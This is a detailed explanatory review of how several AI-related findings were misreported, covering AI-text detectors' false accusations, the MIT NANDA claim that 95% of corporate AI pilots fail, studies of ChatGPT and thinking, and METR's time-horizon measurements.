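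A detector's error rate also depends on which labels count as an accusation. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Very few were labeled "AI", but both detectors made noticeably more mistakes when the researchers also counted "mixed" as an accusation. A university that investigates every "mixed" result but quotes the low error rate for "AI" is using the wrong figure.

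### Counting false accusations

Even a low error rate can affect many people when a university checks everything its students write. Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the university had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and estimated that the detector had wrongly flagged almost 1,500. When Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in 2023, it estimated that the tool could have wrongly labelled about 750 of 75,000 papers.

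Both universities got these numbers by assuming that 1% of papers would be wrongly flagged, not by counting students who turned out to be innocent. At the rate Pangram achieved on the 5,000 abstracts, 150,000 human-written assignments would produce about 30 false flags. That rate may not apply to student essays or to another company's detector, but it shows how much the estimate depends on an error rate that neither university appears to have measured.

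Washington State's disciplinary record is more direct evidence of trouble. A third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The boards were deciding whether the university had proved its case, so some of those students may have used AI, but they all went through a hearing on evidence the boards considered too weak.

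DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a machine-written news brief in Chinese, reports that a student at Adelphi University in New York won a court ruling in January 2026 after the university accused him of submitting an essay written entirely by AI. He had presented results from other detectors that put the AI share at 0%. According to the brief, the court overturned the misconduct finding because the university had denied him a proper appeal and relied too heavily on Turnitin's result.

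## The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail

In August 2025, the business press reported that, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. A pilot is a limited trial a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a tool. The number came from a report in which about 5% of organisations had successfully adopted an AI tool made for a specific task, but most of the other 95% had never piloted such a tool.

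Workado exaggerated a clear result. Much of the confusion about the 95% figure, however, was already in the original report, so the journalists who spread the figure are only partly to blame.

### What the researchers counted

In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) call their findings preliminary. They produced the report with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards for AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

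The 95% figure seems to come from a single chart about two kinds of tool. The first kind is general-purpose chatbots and assistants, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The second is task-specific or "custom" tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. Out of every 100 organisations, the chart shows:

| | Custom tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
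| Investigated | 60 | 80 |
| Piloted | 20 | 50 |
| Successfully implemented | 5 | 40 |
| Successes as a share of those that piloted | 25% | 80% |

The last row is not in the chart but follows from the two rows above it.

Challapally and colleagues counted a custom tool as successfully implemented if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. In an appendix, they define success differently, as use beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets, and state that they measured returns six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that six months may be too short and understate success. Large firms in their sample took nine months or more to go from pilot to full implementation, so some pilots counted as failures may have been unfinished.

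### Five out of 100, or five out of 20

Of the 100 organisations in the table, 80 never piloted a custom tool, including 40 that never investigated one. Of the 20 that ran a pilot, 5 succeeded (25%) and 15 did not. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares the headline to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when 80% of them have never been on a date.

For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues used the more sensible denominator, which is the organisations that ran a pilot. They give a "pilot-to-implementation" rate of about 83%, close to 40 divided by 50. In the paragraph before, they give custom tools a "95% failure rate", which makes sense only if organisations that never tried a custom tool count as failures. If they had counted only organisations that ran a pilot in both cases, they would have compared success rates of roughly 80% for chatbots and 25% for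 custom tools. Custom tools would still have looked much worse, but a 25% success rate would have made a far less dramatic headline.

The 25% has its own problem, because it is a share of organisations, not of pilots. If each of the 20 organisations ran five pilots, and five organisations had one success each, a quarter of the organisations would have succeeded but only 5 of the 100 pilots. Fortune's headline could therefore be true, even though the chart does not support it. The interview questions covered how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many it had since deployed at scale. The answers might have shown whether the headline was true, but they are not in the report.

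Nor do Challapally and colleagues stick to one description of the 5%. At different points, it is:

- the organisations getting more than "zero return" from generative AI
- the "integrated AI pilots" that are "extracting millions in value"
- the custom tools that reach production, meaning everyday use
- the large companies with AI tools built into their work at scale.

A tool that saves each accountant an hour a week could be in production without being worth millions. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, points out that the chart does not make clear whether the 5% is a share of all organisations, of those that investigated custom tools or of those that piloted one. The report's opening summary suggests all organisations, since it gives the 60%, 20% and 5% in one sentence about organisations, but other passages suggest a share of pilots or tools.

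Challapally and colleagues also write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools built in-house. At those rates, the overall figure would be at least 33%, which is inconsistent with 5% or even 25%. But a table shortly afterwards labels almost the same numbers as percentages "of deployments". If that label is right, two-thirds of the successful tools came from partnerships, and the numbers don't measure how often pilots succeed.

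The "zero return" claim is the hardest to defend. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, noted in a widely read LinkedIn post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, that a tool without a "marked and sustained" effect may still have brought some return. He also said he could find no other support for the 95%. The chart shows 40% of organisations successfully using general chatbots. Challapally and colleagues discount this use because it mostly helps individual workers and does not show up in profits. That may be correct, but the hours those workers save are still a return.

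### How few companies the 5% represents

The chart does not include a sample size. Challapally and colleagues describe its figures as "directionally accurate" and say they are based on individual interviews, with samples that vary by category. If all 52 interviews contributed, 5% would be about three organisations.

Three out of 52 is 5.8%. A standard method for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result. If two more of the interviewed organisations had reported a success, the rate would have been almost 10%.

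The 25% is even less certain. About ten of the 52 organisations would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Both intervals assume that the organisations were a random sample of companies, which they were not. Challapally and colleagues warn that companies willing to talk about their AI projects may be more experimental or more cautious than others, so the bias could go either way. They mention calculating confidence intervals "where applicable" but do not report one for the 5%.

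### Fortune's version

Fortune was one of the first outlets to cover the report. Its story, Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), appeared on 18 August with "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" in its headline. In the text, Estrada wrote that about 5% of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". This is a stricter test than the one in the report, where a productivity gain was enough.

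Estrada also wrote that the research was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. It was based on 52 interviews and a survey of 153 people, according to the report. It is unclear where the larger figures came from, and they were still in the online article in June 2026. She also said that tools built in-house succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, but by the report's figures they succeeded half as often. Three days after her article appeared, Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, repeated the sample sizes and the "one-third" in a longer analysis, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025).

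Fortune is responsible for these errors but not for the 95% figure. Estrada quoted the "95% failure rate" directly from the report, and she had interviewed Aditya Challapally, its lead author. The report's opening paragraph also contains a sentence about 5% of pilots. A journalist might have noticed the problem by checking the chart, but it is harder to blame one for trusting the researchers' own summary of their results.

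Most people who wanted to check the chart could not. Werbach found a form on the NANDA website instead of the report. He filled it in, received nothing, and eventually found a copy attached to someone's LinkedIn post. According to Sanders, academics were still asking on social media days later where to get one. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that MIT had moved the report behind the form after the bad publicity, whereas Wiblin and Sanders describe it as unavailable from the start.

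Other outlets then wrote their own versions. Sanders lists a Forbes headline that 95% of "enterprise AI" fails and an Axios headline about "zero returns" for 95% of companies. The Axios headline was close to the report's first sentence, so an editor could have read the report and still published a misleading claim.

Fortune (2025) also covered the more favourable results the next day. It reported that workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Reading both stories would have given a fairer picture of the report, in which employees were using AI heavily but many company projects had yet to show results.

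### The MIT name and the authors' interests

The report's cover reads "MIT NANDA", and two of the four people named on it, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, were MIT academics. Journalists shortened this to "MIT", a name that many readers take as a sign of careful research. But the only reviewer the report names is Chari. MIT confirmed in December 2025 that its investigators had been involved and that the work was unpublished and not peer-reviewed.

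The authors also stood to gain from a finding that most existing corporate AI tools fail. They attribute the failures to tools that cannot remember or learn from feedback, and argue that companies should buy agents that can. They name NANDA among the technologies that will enable such agents, and warn that companies are running out of time to act. According to Wiblin, the two academics were working on systems for AI agents, Challapally was a Microsoft product manager working on agents, and the fourth author, Chris Pease, had founded a company in the same field.

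This does not show that they distorted anything. In Fortune, Kahn raised NANDA's possible incentive but saw no sign that the project had skewed its results. NANDA's name is also on the cover and in the acknowledgements, so the connection was not secret. But the report does not plainly state that its authors work on the kind of product it recommends.

The evidence for their diagnosis is mixed. Users complained that their tools failed to learn from feedback. But when the researchers asked what stopped AI projects from growing, the top answer was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. Neither is mainly a problem of memory, and the second counts against their claim that model quality does not seem to explain the failures.

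### The fall in share prices

Technology shares fell on Tuesday 19 August, the day after Fortune's first story. The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, closed down 1.4%, while the chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir lost 9.4% (Fortune, 2025). Both companies' shares were falling again on Wednesday morning.

Many people connected the two events. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, wrote that the report appeared to have sparked the sell-off "in part". Tairov reported that a trader close to a large technology fund had told the Financial Times that "this story scares people". Malik (2025) reported that Marko Kolanovic, a former chief strategist at JPMorgan, had already shared a post about the study on the Monday.

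There were plenty of other reasons to sell:

- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said late the previous week that investors were overexcited about AI. Kahn notes that Altman was talking about private start-ups, but traders applied the remark to everything.
- The Stack mentions reports that Meta had frozen hiring for its AI teams.
- Nvidia's shares had risen 35.5% since the start of the year and Palantir's had more than doubled, so many investors already thought them too expensive.
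- Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, pointed out that a rush to sell can easily become chaotic when so many people hold the same popular shares.

AP's *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025) called the study only "one possible contributor", citing an analyst at the bank UBS. On the Wednesday, the S&P 500, a broader index, was heading for its fourth loss in a row, so it had begun to slip on the Friday before Fortune's story. Kahn says that earlier surveys with similar results had not hurt share prices, and he suspects that investors were looking for an excuse to sell.

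The report probably contributed to the drop, because people in the market said it did, but nobody can tell how much from two days of prices with so much else going on. Wiblin's description of the study as a myth that "moved global markets" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The drop was also modest in context. Fortune (2025) reported that over August as a whole, the Nasdaq 100 lost 0.16% and the S&P 500 gained 3.56%.

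### From a headline to a letter to the Treasury

The Guardian was still repeating the figure in October 2025, after the sell-off. Its article *Bank of England warns of growing risk that AI bubble could burst* (2025) reported the central bank's warning about overpriced AI shares and said that MIT research "showed" that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. By then, Werbach's criticism had been public for more than a month, and BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) had summarised the main objections.

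The same month, NAFEMS (2025), an association for engineering simulation, wrote that only 5% of AI tools "developed in-house" reach full use. The report's figure also covered tools bought from vendors, so an engineering firm might have wrongly concluded that buying a tool would avoid the problem.

In January 2026, US senators used the claim in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They argued that AI companies were not earning enough to repay their debts, and cited as evidence that MIT researchers had found "no measurable business returns" at 95% of companies. The senators' worry about debt does not depend on this figure, and they also cited analysts' estimates of the revenue the industry needs. But an official reading the letter would think that researchers had measured returns at a representative group of companies.

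The claim was also based on pilots from 2024 and early 2025, which used models well behind the best available when the senators wrote. Even if the result had been sound, anyone citing it would have needed to say when the pilots took place.

Some corrections erred in AI's favour. Wiblin suggests the headline should have said that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". But the chart counts organisations, not applications, and a productivity gain was enough to qualify as a success. His version therefore repeats two of the mistakes in the coverage he criticises.

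### What other surveys found

The report's weaknesses do not mean that most corporate AI projects were succeeding. Werbach himself wrote that there were good reasons to doubt whether generative AI was earning enough to justify the spending on it. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global, a financial data company, that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. Both figures suggest that many pilots never come into regular use. The failure rate also depends heavily on what is counted, since a company may keep a pilot going for a long time without abandoning it or putting it into production.

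HSBC's *Beyond the bubble* (2025) describes a far more positive survey, by Wharton and the consultancy GBK, in which 74% of companies reported a positive return on generative AI. HSBC's analysts thought it implausible that the success rate had jumped from 5% to nearly 75% in three months, and concluded that such results depend heavily on the method. They recommend tracking answers to the same survey over time. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, has collected more than 130 cases in which companies cited gains from AI. He acknowledges that it went looking for successes, so the collection can show that some projects work but not what share of them do.

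In a more recent survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had not changed. This is disappointing for a technology with so much money behind it, but it does not mean that the other 63% had failed pilots. Some may have saved time without increasing their profits, or may have been unable to separate AI's effect from other factors.

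## Studies of AI and thinking reported as proof of brain damage

In June 2025, an MIT paper, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), made news around the world. The researchers recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays and found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. Many people heard that ChatGPT makes its users stupid, which the researchers had not tested.

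A larger study was also misrepresented in 2026. People who lost access to a chatbot after a short session did worse on the next three problems than people who never had one. The University of California, Berkeley announced this under the headline "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things".

### Essays with and without ChatGPT

Kosmyna's team at the MIT Media Lab recruited 60 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, a Nature news story reprinted in Scientific American. Participants had 20 minutes to write each essay, on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, such as "should we always think before we speak?"

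The analysis covers 54 people in three groups of 18. The first group could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The second could use Google without its AI-generated answers, and the third had to write without the internet. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions.

The participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which measure tiny voltage changes from brain activity. Connectivity was strongest in the people who wrote unaided, weaker in the Google users and weakest in the ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them afterwards.

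Eighteen people then came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. All wrote about a topic they had already covered. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose when they wrote unaided, but not to the level of people who had written unaided from the start. This is the study's only evidence that using a chatbot might have an after-effect.

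In the other half of the switch, people who had written unaided showed more brain connectivity once they had ChatGPT, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI switches off the brain. Adam Green, a cognitive neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Nature that this increase was the opposite of what one might expect.

### What EEG connectivity can show

"Connectivity" here means a statistical relationship between signals. Roughly, the researchers calculate whether the signal at one electrode helps predict the signal at another, and repeat this for slower and faster brain rhythms. The result describes brain activity during a task. It does not show the brain's structure, so it cannot reveal structural damage, and it does not measure intelligence.

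Kosmyna told Nature that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It may mean that someone is deeply engaged, but it can also be a sign of inefficient thinking or of being overwhelmed.

Brain activity often falls when a tool takes over some of the work. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes an older experiment at University College London, in which the part of the brain that normally reflects future plans became less active when people set themselves an external reminder. This drop is not evidence that reminders, such as shopping lists, damage the brain. Writing an essay and checking a chatbot's essay are also different tasks, so it would be surprising if they produced the same EEG readings.

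To show lasting harm, researchers would have to test people's unaided writing before and after a long period of AI use, and compare them with similar people who had not used AI. The fourth session did a little of this, but nobody kept their old tool for a fourth essay, so the effect of switching tools can't be separated from the effect of returning to a familiar topic. Green made a similar point about the topics.

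### Objections to the statistics

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed criticism in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They praise the dataset but argue that the original researchers drew stronger conclusions than it supports.

Their main concern is the number of participants. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, and many researchers settle for an 80% chance. The same calculation then gives roughly 100 people, still nearly twice the number in the study.

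Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If no pair really differed between the groups, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They mention a correction for this problem, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently it was applied.

A "significant connection" in the paper is one that was stronger in one group than in another. A group with few such connections may still have had plenty of brain activity, so counting them is a poor way to judge how hard a group was thinking. Which group had more also depended on the frequency range. Stanković and colleagues found that in the beta range, one of the faster rhythms, the ChatGPT users had more of these connections than the people who wrote unaided.

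The results on memory and ownership also have simpler explanations. A chatbot had written some of the text, so people who felt less ownership of it may have been right. The Google users quoted their essays about as well as the people with no tools. If handing work to a tool always impaired thinking, the Google users should have done somewhat worse.

Finally, the paper itself contains mistakes. The results section says that, in the fourth session, people who had given up ChatGPT quoted more accurately than people who had just started using it, but the discussion says the reverse.

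The main finding is plausible despite these problems. People who let a chatbot write for them are likely to remember less of the text than people who wrote every sentence themselves. The detailed EEG results and the after-effect are much less certain.

### How the finding became "dumber"

Transformer reports that the coverage quickly turned into headlines about ChatGPT "making you dumber", and that people on LinkedIn lamented that its users were "going cognitively bankrupt". In Time magazine, Chow wrote that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay" and often ended up copying and pasting. Chow also told readers that the sample was small and that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

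Publications for specialists were still overstating the findings months later. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025), written for people who work with technology in universities, cited the study as an example of research that had "revealed the harmful impacts of AI on cognitive processes". Its summary of the experiment is mostly accurate, but "harmful" is the writer's own conclusion. A university that accepted it might restrict chatbots because of an experiment in which each student wrote three short essays.

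A more serious error appears in *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper about a writing tool designed not to write text for its users. It credits the MIT researchers with showing that connectivity stayed low even when people were told to treat the AI as a "thinking partner". The experiment had no such condition. Such a result would be evidence that using a chatbot more thoughtfully doesn't help, and the paper uses it to justify the design of its tool.

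Transformer's article correcting the headlines still suggested that AI used as a replacement for thinking "might prevent users from learning anything at all". The researchers' only test of learning was to ask people about their own essays.

### The researchers' part

Two of the researchers, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), tried to stop the exaggeration with *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*. They answer "No!" to the question of whether language models are making us dumber. They ask people, especially journalists, not to use terms such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm", "damage", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". They also complain that many people and media outlets had used language models to summarise the paper. Its length of 206 pages made that tempting, but AI-written summaries can leave out a study's limits, just as human ones can.

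Kosmyna was careful in interviews too. She told Nature that the study had found no "dumbness in the brain, no stupidity, no brain on vacation". On whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think, she said, "We don't have any of these answers in this paper."

But the paper's wording made the misunderstanding more likely. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* recalls "This is your brain on drugs", an American anti-drug advertisement from the 1980s in which an egg fries in a pan. That title makes it harder to object when people write about brain damage. The abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". "Underperformed" implies that low connectivity is a failure, though Kosmyna told Nature that it need not be. A reporter who read only the abstract could reasonably have concluded that the users' brains were working worse.

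The subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". The metaphor comes from software, where programmers have used "debt" since 1992 to describe the problems they must deal with later if they release immature code quickly. Applied to the mind, it implies that people who save effort now will have problems later, and that those problems will grow. To show this, the researchers would have needed to test people's unaided writing repeatedly, but they did so only once, with some of the 18 people in the fourth session.

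According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), other researchers have since used the phrase for students who lose the ability to work independently, or for teams of programmers who no longer share an understanding of their own software. Both may be real problems, but an EEG study of essay-writing is not evidence for either.

In their FAQ, Kosmyna and Hauptmann say they released the paper before peer review to get wider feedback sooner on a pressing topic. Chow gives a different reason, that Kosmyna wanted to draw attention to her concerns. Both reasons are understandable, but researchers who publish early to raise the alarm should expect their warnings to reach more people than their caveats do. The FAQ said that peer review had begun and might take up to two years. The paper's Media Lab page still listed it as a preprint in August 2026, and *PAUSE* (2026),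 a paper from that September, also cites it as one.

The MIT Media Lab publicized the attention in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, which lists outlets that had covered the work, "from CNN to The New Yorker", and gives the core finding as "overreliance on AI may reduce functional brain connectivity and memory recall". The researchers did not study overreliance. They assigned one group to use ChatGPT, and its members did so for about an hour in all before the switch. The page does not mention the number of participants, the lack of peer review or the researchers' plea to journalists.

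### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The study behind the Berkeley headline, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), did not measure the brain. It consisted of three experiments on participants recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the first two, participants solved increasingly difficult fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. In the third, they answered reading questions from SAT practice materials.

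The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with a chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot, GPT-5, already had the solution to each problem, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems in the first experiment, 11 in the second and five in the third, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning. Everyone then had three more problems to do alone. They could skip any of these, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

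| Last three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The researchers also express these gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by how much individuals vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The gaps in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42, and the gaps in skipping were 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42.

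The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the chatbot. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. Liu and colleagues point out the problem, and they fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared.

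With that correction and nearly twice as many people, the gap in problems solved shrank by more than half, to about one problem for every six people. The gap in skipping, the researchers' measure of persistence, was no longer statistically significant. So the largest experiment, which was also the better of the two on fractions, gives the headline the least support. The reading experiment did find a clear difference in skipping, but there the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

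How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, whereas those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same share as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot. The few who ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without AI, which suggests that they were already better at fractions or more motivated.

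The researchers tested everyone immediately after removing the chatbot. They say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. The headline's phrase "erodes your ability" implies a lasting effect.

### The argument over the Berkeley headline

Berkeley called the work a "landmark study" in its press release of 9 October 2026. Two days later, the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the release on Bluesky. *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026) recounts the argument that followed.

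Bergstrom compared the experiment to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. Someone who loses a shovel may well give up sooner without having become weaker or lazier. The second experiment partly allowed for this, because the people without AI also had a sidebar that disappeared. But theirs contained only solutions they had already seen, so they lost much less help than the people with AI did.

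However, the comparison does not account for differences in practice. People without AI had worked through all the earlier problems themselves and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, while some of those with AI had done little more than copy answers. Part of the gap in problems solved may therefore come from a small but real loss of learning, which a teacher would care about even if nobody's character had changed.

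Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, replied that the press was "really misrepresenting our study" by implying that ten minutes of AI use erodes thinking. He said this was not the authors' fault. Bergstrom disagreed "vehemently". He argued that a newspaper may not let scientists check a story, but a university press office does, and scientists have a duty to check it.

Cutts, a science journalist who admits to being delighted by the headline, mostly sides with Bergstrom on press releases. Cutts describes them as advertisements that institutions write to attract the media, though they look like news stories. Scientists have considerable control over press releases but almost none over what reporters, podcasters and bloggers do next. Overall, Cutts thinks scientists have more control than they might believe, "but it's still not a lot".

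This seems right, although responsibility was not shared equally here. Dubey works at the University of California, Los Angeles, and may never have had a chance to edit Berkeley's release. Brian Christian, the co-author at Berkeley, was better placed to edit it.

The release also came months after the first exaggerated headlines. *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?* (Health Nerd, 2026) answers "Probably not" and traces the phrase to a Wired headline. In May, *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) had presented wrong answers about fractions as a finding about the brain, and Carnegie Mellon University, where the study's lead author works, put a copy of the article on its website. In June, *Ten Minutes With AI and Students Tap Out, Study Warns* (Hoodline, 2026) described the paid volunteers as students.

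The authors had supplied some of this language. NewsNation's *Using AI for just minutes reduces focus and persistence, new study warns* (2026) quoted them as saying they had shown that "just 10-15 minutes of AI interaction" can cause significant impairments. By October they had removed the duration from the matching sentence in their conclusion. But the paper still compares AI use to slowly boiling a frog, and its title doesn't limit the claim to particular tasks, people or lengths of time. In Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, Dubey warned of a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of". That was a prediction about AI in education, and the experiments lasted about 15 minutes. Dubey was right that the headlines misrepresented the results, but readers who had seen that warning could reasonably have thought the authors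 agreed with the headlines.

Unlike the MIT paper, this one has passed peer review, and its authors presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in autumn 2026, according to a Chinese article, *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (冀, 2026). But the article misreports the second experiment. It says that people who lost access to the chatbot either answered wrongly or gave up, but they solved 71% of the problems.

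### What is known about AI and learning

Good evidence shows that people learn less from an exercise when AI does it for them. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. They cite another trial in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software. The analysis found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve, and later remembered less in supervised tests. Hints and guiding questions seem to do less harm than ready-made answers. None of these studies shows brain damage, and researchers do not yet know how years of regular use affect people's ability to think for themselves.

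## Two METR measurements used to argue opposite things about AI progress

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, especially on long tasks they carry out by themselves. In 2025 it published two results that seem to contradict each other. In March it reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. In July it reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI.

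People who expected AI to transform the economy shared the first result, usually as a chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have posted it endlessly on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. The second result was just as useful to people who thought AI was overhyped. The two results are compatible, and METR had explained the limits of both.

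### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To measure it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four. Another task, which takes nearly an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another.

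The researchers then timed skilled people on the tasks. They set each task's length to the average time of those who succeeded, using a geometric mean to limit the influence of very slow attempts. For 21 tasks they had no such times, so they estimated the length themselves.

Each AI model attempted every task about eight times, with software that let it use tools. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

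Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours. In METR's formula, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. If β is 1, the formula gives:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

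This model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of 30 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. The real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and answers to common questions, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

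Kwa and colleagues compared the horizons with the models' release dates. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What people took the chart to mean

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR about the paper's limits. He still believed the core results but thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

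METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. It is commonly misread as the length of time an AI can work alone. An AI that succeeds at a task that takes a person two hours usually finishes it several times faster. If a model spends all day on a task that takes a person ten minutes, that is not evidence of a long horizon.

Journalists and social media users also treated the chart as a measure of AI in general. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. A doubling of the time horizon does not mean that AI has become twice as capable or twice as useful. Kwa points out that even if an AI needs help half as often, each failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. In *The latest AI scaling graph*,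 Marcus complained that social media posts applied the result to tasks in general, which the researchers had not done.

When METR applied the same method to other domains, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa gives Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

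A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every job that takes less than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR says its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire or freelancer would need than to the time needed by someone who already knows the project, so the AI may compare much less well with the people already doing the job.

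### How precise the numbers are

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable because the models all attempt the same tasks, but he saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

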